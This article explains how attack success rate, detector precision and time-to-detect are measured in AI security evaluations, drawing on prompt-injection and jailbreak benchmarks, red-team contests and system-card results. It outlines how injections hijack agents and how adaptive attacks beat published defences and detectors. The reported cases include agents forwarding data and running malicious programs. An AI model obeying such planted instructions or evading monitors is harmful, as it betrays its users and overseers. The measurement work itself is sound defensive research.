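# Metrics for AI security evaluation: attack success rate, detection precision, time-to-detect and the setting of targets

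## What do the three metrics measure?

In a security evaluation of an AI system, evaluators run a planned series of attacks and count how many succeed and how many a monitor detects. Most of the systems evaluated run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. Some are chatbots. Others are agents, which also act through tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, so a successful attack on one can move money or leak files as well as produce bad text.

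AI security evaluations mostly report three metrics. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. *Precision* is the share of a detector's alarms that point to real attacks. *Time-to-detect* is the time from the start of an attack to the first valid alarm. All three are simple to calculate but easy to misread, because each depends on choices that do not appear in the number, such as which attacks the evaluators ran, who judged the outcome, how much harmless traffic the detector processed, and when timing began. Conventions for these choices are still new. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requested comments on draft guidance. The request, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

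### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is user input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, began playing with the delivery firm DPD's chatbot after he couldn't get it to connect him to a person. The chatbot said its rules barred swearing but swore anyway when Beauchamp asked, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (2024).

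In a *prompt injection*, an attacker who is not the user hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, put a line in his LinkedIn profile telling any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. NDTV's *Job Seeker Outsmarts AI Recruiters With Flan Recipe Trick* reports that he then received a recruiter's message with a job opportunity and a full flan recipe. Mattis did not need access to the recruiter's software because he controlled a page that it would read.

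NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A jailbreak comes from the system's primary user, while what the taxonomy calls *indirect* prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the user. NIST's agent-security researchers also call indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when the target is an agent.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Whether a model can be hijacked therefore does little to distinguish it from others, so evaluators measure how often it happens.

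### The parts of an evaluation

The *system under test* is the model together with the developer's instructions to it, its tools and its defences. A result for one part does not carry over to the whole. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same defence, a monitor in the core of the operating system, on agents running on four different models. The defence's success rate against attacks ranged from 61.1% with one model to 100.0% with another.

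The *threat model* specifies who attacks, what they want, what they know and how often they may try. In the work of Kashyap and colleagues, the attacker controls web pages, documents, search results and other material that the agent reads, but not the user's task or the developer's instructions. The attacker also knows how the defence works, including the confidence threshold at which it intervenes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who controls what the tools return but has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it. A defence that does well against the second attacker may do badly against the first, so a success rate is close to meaningless without its threat model.

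The *test suite* is the stored set of attacks and harmless inputs, with rules for scoring the outcome. AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich, is a widely used test suite for agents. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that each test pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task. While working on the user task, the agent encounters data containing instructions to carry out the injection task. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

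The suite needs harmless inputs because only they can trigger false alarms. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tests a detector that sets traps among an agent's tools, such as fake tools that no legitimate task would need. The detector raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, five for each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary user tasks.

Two further parts, the *judge* and the *detector*, are easy to confuse because a language model can serve as either. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the judge is fixed code that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. The detector is a program or model that raises an alarm when it classifies an input or action as part of an attack. The judge is given the attacker's goal and has time to inspect the result,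 while a detector in a working system has neither advantage. The evaluator scores the detector against labels that the detector does not have access to.

### The definitions

With these parts in place, the attack success rate is a plain fraction:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that the judge marks as achieved}}{\text{attacks carried out}}$$

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives an idea of current attack success rates. Across seven models on AgentDojo, attacks with a fixed target succeeded in 0.0% to 2.2% of cases with one attempt and in 1.5% to 5.9% within three attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts a reported rate allows. These rates count only cases in which the agent reached the planted text. Including cases in which the agent never encountered the attack would have lowered them.

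Precision has alarms, not attacks, in the denominator:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{alarms that point to real attacks}}{\text{all alarms}}$$

Time-to-detect is a duration for any single attack, and it becomes a fraction when an evaluator averages it:

$$\text{mean time-to-detect} = \frac{\text{sum of the delays from attack start to first valid alarm}}{\text{number of attacks detected}}$$

TechTarget's *mean time to detect (MTTD)* gives the example of an ordinary IT department with eight incidents in a month. The detection delays range from 15 to 406 minutes and total 1,166, for a mean of 145.75 minutes. This average leaves out attacks that nobody notices, because they have no detection delay to count.

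The unit for time-to-detect depends on the system. Intrusions into company networks are measured in days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant's median "dwell time", the period an intruder goes unnoticed, rose from 11 days to 14. For attacks on computer-controlled physical equipment, *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) counts short windows of measurement data, and a detector that fires in the first full window of the attack scores 0. For AI agents, a natural unit is the step, one action by the agent. How much damage an agent can do in a minute depends on how fast it runs, whereas a count of steps shows how many actions it took before the alarm.

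The word "valid" in the definition excludes false alarms. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marks the step in each recorded run at which the agent first departs from its authorised task. An alarm before that step earns no credit for being early, because the agent was still doing its authorised task and the alarm was false.

### Reading the two-by-two table

Every input is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are a made-up example in which the detector sees 100 attacks and 400 harmless inputs.

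| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 20 (false positives) | 380 (true negatives) | 400 |
| **Total** | 110 | 390 | 500 |

Precision is about 82% (90 of the 110 alarms in the alarm column are real). *Recall*, the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, is 90% (90 of 100 in the attack row). The *false positive rate*, the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, is 5% (20 of 400 in the harmless row).

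A 5% false positive rate means that 5% of harmless inputs raise an alarm. People often misread it as the share of alarms that are false, which in this table is 20 of 110, or about 18%. Precision depends on both rows of the table, so it changes with the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Abbasi and colleagues report base rates of 16% to 86% in the mixed test sets they audited.

Recall also depends on which attempts are counted as attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the study by Rassul and Rashid, the detector raised an alarm on 35.6% of all attack attempts, but it caught 117 of the 129 attacks that the agent obeyed, or 90.7%. The rates differ because the traps react to what an agent does, and an agent that ignores the planted instructions usually does nothing to trigger them. The higher figure is probably the relevant one for a company worried about damage, while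 a company that wants to know who has been trying to attack it would look at the lower.

### Three separate questions

The table doesn't record whether an attack worked. An attack can fail and still set off an alarm, or succeed without setting one off. Rassul and Rashid therefore report the attack success rate and the detection rate as separate metrics, and neither determines the other.

Attack success rate also doesn't measure how much a defence hinders honest users. An agent that refuses every request has a rate of zero. Rassul and Rashid cite a defence called TaskShield, which checks whether an agent is keeping to its task. It lets through only 2.07% of attacks but blocks about 30% of legitimate requests. Evaluators therefore usually also report *utility*, the share of ordinary user tasks that the agent still completes.

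Precision is the share of alarms that were raised by real attacks, and it affects whether the people who receive alarms keep reading them. It does not count missed attacks, so a detector that raises one alarm a year has 100% precision if that alarm is correct, no matter how many attacks it misses.

Neither precision nor recall depends on when the alarm is raised. Felicia and colleagues describe two hypothetical detectors, both 90% accurate, watching an agent whose run takes 20 steps. One raises the alarm at step 4, while most of the harm is still preventable, and the other at the last step, when the alarm can only help explain what happened. They also measured a filter with 847 hand-written rules. It flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent went off its task, which looks like good recall, but more than three-quarters of its alerts fired on harmless code before the agent had done anything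 wrong, and its timing was no better than chance.

Some detectors, such as those Abbasi and colleagues study, are designed to score the record of a session only after it has finished, so they cannot detect an attack early. The paper notes that recall then counts hijacked sessions identified afterwards, not actions prevented. Such an audit is still useful for cleaning up and for catching a repeat offender, but its recall does not measure protection.

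Attack success rate measures how often attacks work, detection precision measures how often alarms are correct, and time-to-detect measures how long it takes to detect an attack, which affects whether the alarm comes soon enough to be useful. A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

### An invented example: the email agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that reads its incoming email, sorts it and drafts replies. All the figures in this example are invented. The agent reads 100,000 messages a day, and 10 of them carry a prompt injection, a base rate of 0.01%. In the threat model, the attacker is an outsider who can email the company but cannot see the agent's instructions. The attacker wants the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address.

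Before release, the company tests the agent on 500 attacks, each with its own goal and one attempt. The judge is a program that searches the outgoing mail for the forwarded message. If it finds that 5 attacks achieved their goal, the attack success rate is 1%. The rate is the same whether the company counts goals or attempts, because each goal gets one attempt.

Once the agent is deployed, a detector monitors the messages it reads and the actions it takes, and sends alarms to a security analyst. The detector's precision in deployment depends on this live traffic, in which harmless messages outnumber attacks by nearly 10,000 to one, and not on the 500 attacks in the suite. Time-to-detect runs from the moment the agent opens a hostile message to the first alarm that correctly identifies it.

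The agent will change after the test. DPD had used AI in its chat service for years before the swearing incident, which the firm blamed on an error after a system update the day before, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. *Continuous integration* is the practice of automatically testing every software change before developers merge it into the shared code or release it to users. For the email agent, this means rerunning the 500 attacks after every new model version, reworded instruction or added tool.

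## What does an attack success rate count?

The email agent's test allowed one attempt per goal, but real attackers can usually try again. When a test allows repeated attempts, "attack success rate" can mean any of several quantities, which can differ more than fiftyfold on the same data.

### Attempts, goals and success within k attempts

The *rate per attempt* is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The *rate per goal* is the number of goals achieved at least once divided by all goals, and it means little unless the evaluator states how many attempts each goal got. If the attacker may try each goal up to k times, the rate per goal is called *success within k attempts*. When k = 1, the two rates are the same.

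Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both counts for prompt injections by Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. The model was tested as an agent in two settings, writing code and operating a computer through its graphical interface. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario (in effect, one attack goal). The results below are for the model with "thinking" (written reasoning before it acts) and without extra safeguards.

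| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% of 8,000 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Computer use | 0.54% of 2,800 | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

The rates per attempt are almost identical, but the successful attacks are distributed differently. In computer use, about 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. None of the 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios succeeded. In coding, about 45 attempts succeeded across 13 scenarios. A developer might fix a single weakness with a targeted change, but weaknesses in a third of the coding scenarios probably need a broader fix.

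A safeguard can appear to help by one count and hurt by the other. Anthropic also tested "probes", which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. With probes on, the share of attack attempts that succeeded in coding scenarios against another model, Claude Mythos 5, fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. Both changes are small and may be due to chance.

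Which count matters depends on the attacker. If someone plants an injection on a web page that thousands of agents each read once, the success rate per attempt gives the expected share of agents compromised. The probability of at least one success within k attempts is a better measure for an attacker who wants one company's confidential files and can keep emailing its agent until it forwards the files.

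### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

People often use this formula to estimate a persistent attacker's success rate from the one-attempt rate. The estimate can be far off, as results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes the chart from the launch announcement, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred.

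The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* credits these figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. The model's system card supports this, since Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark is the only prompt injection test in it with results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The card has two ART charts, one for indirect injections alone and one that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The announcement's chart is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which could fit either one.

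The table compares the reported figures with the formula. Its last column gives the chance of success per attempt that would produce each reported figure if all goals were equally hard.

| Attempts allowed | Reported success | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Implied chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 1.0% |

The last column falls by almost four-fifths, whereas it would be constant if every goal were equally easy and attempts were independent. The most likely reason is that goals differ in difficulty. The attacker achieves the easy ones in the first few attempts and uses the rest on goals it hardly ever achieves.

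The correct calculation gives each goal its own probability and averages afterwards. With G goals, where goal i falls to a single attempt with probability p_i,

$$P(\text{success within } k) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This average cannot exceed what the simple formula gives for the mean of the p_i. Making an easy goal easier adds little, because the attacker would have achieved it within k attempts anyway. The average also cannot fall below the mean itself, and it equals the mean when the attacker always achieves some goals and never achieves the others. A one-attempt rate of 4.7% can therefore correspond to any rate from 4.7% to 99.2% within a hundred attempts.

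In one hypothetical mix that comes close to the reported numbers, 63 of every 100 goals are each achieved on 7.5% of attempts and the other 37 are never achieved. The success rate is then 4.7% at one attempt, 34.1% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. A second mix fits nearly as well, with 45 goals achieved on 10% of attempts, 28 on 1% and 27 never. Its success rates are 4.8%, 32.0% and 62.7%. Within a thousand attempts, however, the first mix is still at 63% while the second reaches 73%. Extrapolating beyond the largest k tested is therefore guesswork, even with three good data points.

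Dependence between attempts may also account for part of the gap. Near-copies of one attack tend to fail together, which lowers the rate of success within k attempts, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it. I expect the first effect to matter more in ART because it uses a stored pool of attacks, but we can't separate dependence from difficulty using only the three published percentages.

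The formula also overestimates attack success in other tests. For Opus 5 in computer use, a success rate of 0.54% per attempt gives 66% within 200 attempts, or about 9 of the 14 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 1. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards, was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives practically 100% long before the 200th attempt.

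An evaluator who has logged every attempt doesn't need to assume equal difficulty. If n attempts at a goal produced c successes, the chance that a random k of those attempts include at least one success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the evaluator averages this over the goals. In the computer-use test, the one weak scenario, with about 15 successes in 200 attempts, gives 55% within ten attempts. The other 13 give zero, so the average is 3.9%. Pooling all the attempts and applying the simple formula would give 5.3%. The calculation treats attempts as interchangeable, so it suits stored attacks better than an attacker whose later attempts build on earlier ones.

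For the invented email agent, the company knows only that attacks achieved 1% of goals when each goal was tried once. If an outsider can send 20 hostile emails in pursuit of the same goal, the success rate within 20 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 18%. To narrow that range much, the company has to try the same goals repeatedly rather than add more goals with one attempt each.

### When two rates can be compared

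Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a defined quantity, just as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among future patients. Two-year survival on a new drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. Yet comparisons of this kind are common in AI security, because different quantities are all called attack success rates.

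To define the quantity, an evaluator must specify what counts as success, which goals matter and how often each arises, and what the attacker knows and can do. The evaluator must also choose an *aggregation*, the rule that combines attempts at a goal into one result. Two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer when the quantities behind them are comparable, which the paper calls *conceptual coherence*, and when each test measures its quantity accurately, which it calls *measurement validity*. A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition.

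In the Shade results above, for example, the testers tuned the coding attacker against earlier models and then ran it on Opus 5, but they tuned the computer-use attacker directly on the test cases. The near-equal rates of 0.56% and 0.54% therefore don't establish that the agent is equally secure in both settings.

#### Best of 392 against one

The paper's main case study is Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two jailbreak methods. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, they reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an established one, GCG.

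Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring model then chose the most promising response for the judge to mark. GCG refined an addition to the request over 500 steps, then collected only one response. The 89% is thus close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% is a one-attempt rate. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, each using a different variant it had produced along the way.

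They then reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest *temperatures* (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), but success within 49 attempts climbed as the temperature rose. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised the success rate of others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is often enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed. A change of setting can therefore help a persistent attacker without changing the one-attempt rate.

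#### Plain repetition as a baseline

In another study that the paper re-examines, Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods by how often they succeeded within about 50 attempts. They gave their baseline, the harmful requests with no jailbreak, only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline success rate was 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the results are not strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to mostly agree. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from asking 50 times. A new method that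 is allowed k attempts per request should at least beat sending the unmodified request k times.

Many of the requests behind the 83% were not dangerous, so the figure does not show that the model gave harmful help on 83% of dangerous requests. One request was for an explanation of the subscription model of adult websites. Among ten requests labelled as forbidden political activity, the paper finds one whose answer would clearly violate the OpenAI policy behind the label, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable. Even with perfect aggregation, a rate based on these requests would not measure how often the model gives harmful help. Errors by the judge cause a similar problem, especially when they are more frequent for one system than another.

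#### Which attack gets the credit

Even "Top-1", a common label for these rates, has two meanings. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if any attack in a set achieves it. Others calculate each attack's success rate across all goals and report the highest. If there are two goals and two attacks, and each attack works on a different goal, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%. The first method suits an attacker who can tailor the attack to each goal, while the second suits one who reuses a template everywhere.

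A difference in attack success rate between categories of harm may also reflect how the requests were written. If a model complies with 80% of requests about adult content and 30% of requests about crime, the crime requests may simply have been more blatant. The comparison becomes meaningful if both sets are samples of what real users ask, since the rates then describe how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

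That standard is hard to meet in security work because attackers pick goals for profit and change them when defences change, so there may be no stable mix of goals to sample from. Evaluators usually have to choose the mix by judgement. If they publish separate results for each goal, readers with different concerns can at least reweight them.

### Published rates by number of attempts

By 2026 the ART benchmark no longer distinguished between Anthropic's models, and the company retired it. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on a replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its makers selected because they worked against several models. The last column of the table below applies the simple formula to the one-attempt rate.

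| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Formula for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula overestimates the rate every time, as it did for Opus 4.5. The size of Opus 5's lead also depends on k. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is roughly 15 times as high as Opus 5's at one attempt and 10 times as high within 15 attempts.

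The 0.2% and Opus 4.5's 4.7% come from tests with different goals and different attacks, so the more than 20-fold drop in injection success reflects both progress in the models and a change of test. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is much safer, because both faced the same benchmark without additional safeguards.

For comparisons across companies, testers reached the other developers' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated two months after the one for Opus 5, describes the newer model as similar or better on every prompt injection evaluation it includes.

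Anthropic's browser tests use another denominator, the attacks that the model encountered. For Opus 4.5, the reported attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. As in *On Task, Off Track*, the rate leaves out attacks that the agent never reached, so it does not predict how many planted attacks will succeed. The sample sizes, roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per bar in the chart, suggest that 8.0% is a rate per attempt, although the caption mentions 100 attempts per environment and could be read as meaning success within 100 attempts.

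For Opus 5, the browser test consisted of ten attempts at each of 129 environments, chosen so that the agent always saw the attack. With thinking on and no safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and 11 of the 129 environments had at least one success. With the strongest safeguards on, no attempts succeeded. The 8.0% and 3.70% rates again come from two different tests.

Many developers publish less than this. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 series and Meta's Llama models, and found results for increasing numbers of attempts only in Anthropic's. OpenAI gave a single score, from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google had published no injection benchmark for its models. Without a result for a second value of k, a reader can only place the success rate for repeated attempts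 within the wide range between the one-attempt rate and the formula's result.

A score may also appear as *robustness*, which is one minus the attack success rate. A rise in robustness from 98% to 99% looks minor, but it halves the attack success rate from 2% to 1%. Neither figure shows whether the developer counted attempts or goals, so the developer has to state this beside the number.

### What to publish with a rate

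A reader needs the following facts to interpret an attack success rate or compare it with another:

- The raw counts behind the percentage, and whether they are attempts or goals. "13 of 40 scenarios" is more useful than "32.5%", and it lets readers work out the statistical uncertainty for themselves.
- The number of attempts per goal, with results for at least two values of k if the attacker can retry. Results for each goal are better still, because anyone can then calculate success within any k up to the number tested.
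- How the attempts differ. Repeating one attack, running through a stored list and adapting to the system's responses are different threats.
- The aggregation rule, including whether any attack may achieve a goal or a single attack must work across all of them.
- Where the goals and attacks came from, and whether anyone selected or tuned them on the system under test or on its rivals.
- Which attempts the evaluator left out, such as those in which the agent never saw the attack.
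- The exact system: model version, temperature, thinking setting, tools and active safeguards.
- The success criterion, the judge that applied it and the judge's known error rates on this system.

For the email agent, the report would replace "1%" with something like this: "The attacks achieved 5 of 500 goals, with one attempt at each. They were written in advance without access to the agent, and every hostile email reached it. The detector was off. A program checked outgoing mail for the forwarded message." These few lines show that nobody has yet tested what happens when the sender tries again.

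## How does the choice of attacker change the rate?

The company tested the email agent with 500 attacks written in advance by someone without access to the agent. The resulting 1% success rate is specific to those attacks. The rate could be much higher against an attacker who watches how the agent responds and revises each message.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. The model had extended thinking on and no additional safeguards. The older version achieved none of its goals within 200 attempts, while the stronger version achieved 78.6% of them.

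### Four kinds of attacker

A *static suite* is a stored list of attacks that evaluators run unchanged on every system. *Transferred attacks* are stored attacks that have already worked on some other model. In *automated adaptive search*, a program (usually built around a language model) tries an attack and revises it based on the response. A *human red team* is a group of people who look for attacks, often for prizes.

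| Attacker | Cost | Repeatability | What a low rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static suite | Low: little beyond the price of running the system | High: the attacks never change | The system resists these known attacks |
| Transferred attacks | Low to run, though someone must first find them | High | The system lacks the weaknesses that these attacks exploited in other models |
| Automated adaptive search | Higher: many queries for each goal | Partial: each run produces new attacks | This program failed within its budget |
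| Human red team | Highest: prizes, staff and weeks of organising | Low: people differ in skill and learn as they go | These people failed with the time and information they had |

A high rate in any row proves a weakness. How much a low rate shows depends on how strong the attacker was, and even the best attacker can't prove that a system is secure. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), evaluators can at most try very hard to break a defence and fail.

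### Retesting published defences

Nasr and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either stored attacks or generic automated ones with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

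Three of the defences allow a direct comparison on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

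Filters that screen inputs did little better. Search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Knowing the defence also helped the attacker. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the method and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

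These jumps combine two changes, because an adaptive search both tailors its attacks to the defence and gets many tries at each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how far extra tries alone can raise a rate by repeating requests to Llama 2. An exercise by NIST and the UK AI Security Institute separates the two changes better. Their red team attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. AgentDojo normally gives each attack one attempt, so most of that increase probably came from better attacks rather than extra tries.

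The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments, even though they were not designed for them, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system. Before this exercise, the model had looked like a clear advance, because it resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Across five malicious tasks, NIST measured an average success rate of 57% (80% when each attack got 25 attempts), but this average hides large differences between tasks. Attacks rarely succeeded in stealing a large amount of user data, while they often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which is among the most damaging things an attacker can do.

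### Attacks that transfer from other models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the public contest described earlier, in which participants tried to hijack agents on 13 models. During the contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

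The rates on this stored set were much higher, from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba. This is expected, because every attack in the set had worked at least once, while the contest rates included all the failed attempts. The order of the models also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest rate in the contest, but its 45% on the stored attacks was lower than the rates for Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

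The success rate of transferred attacks depends heavily on which models they first succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. NIST also concludes from the contest that attacks that beat robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but that the reverse is uncommon. If evaluators collect most of their attacks from weak models, a strong model will almost certainly have a low rate.

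Even the 2.5% for Opus 4.5 overstates how often attacks transfer. The researchers did not remove a model's own attacks before retesting it, and at least half of the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on it again. These repeats account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes, or about a third or more, and are not transfers. The rest of the 44 failed when retested, which is a reason to run each stored attack several times.

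The same caution applies to Claude Opus 5's zero attack success rate in the browser test with safeguards on, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls "a big deal". Anthropic had introduced a set of 129 browser environments with Opus 4.8. It used attacks that professional red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warned that these might miss weaknesses specific to other models. If the Opus 5 test used the same attacks, as seems likely, the result is good evidence that Opus 5 and its safeguards stop attacks that worked on an older model, but weaker evidence of how they would hold up if skilled people spent a month attacking Opus 5 itself.

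### Human red teams

Contests give some idea of the price of human testing. A month-long challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 62,000 succeeded, and the organisers paid $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of the platform, staff and judging.

Success rates in that challenge ranged from 1.47% to 6.49% per attempt, but participants broke every model many times on each of the 44 target behaviours. A contest's denominator includes beginners' attempts and quick experiments, so its rate per attempt is a poor measure of what the best attackers can do. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, participants submitted only about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts for judging, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.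 Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 at a rate of only 0.5%, but they still achieved 13 of 37 goals.

People still seem to find attacks that programs miss. On a subset of tests by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their contest collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven, because more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and a single success by any of them counted for the whole group. Still, the result shows that a failed automated search doesn't prove that no attack exists.

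Contest conditions also favour the attacker in some ways. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to trigger, which an outsider would normally have to discover. But each attack had to work through one planted text in a single turn, rather than build up over several exchanges.

A contest also takes longer to arrange than an automated test. Anthropic ran a one-week contest with prizes for attacks on Opus 4.8 and other models, but says it was still preparing the equivalent for Opus 5 when that model's system card appeared.

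### The Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 study

The most useful comparison of attackers holds the list of goals fixed. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used four kinds of automated jailbreak on three Anthropic models, drawing on the same list of 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the response was harmful. (An earlier version of the study used three judges.)

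| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search, which explores several revisions at once | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

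Against Opus 4.8, tree search, the strongest adaptive attack, has 50 times the success rate of the static attacks. Part of that gap arises because the two rates use different units. The static rate is per attempt, with six disguises for each request, whereas tree search gets one result per request however many revisions it tries. The 80 static successes could have covered at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Counted by request, tree search is therefore still at least eight times as successful.

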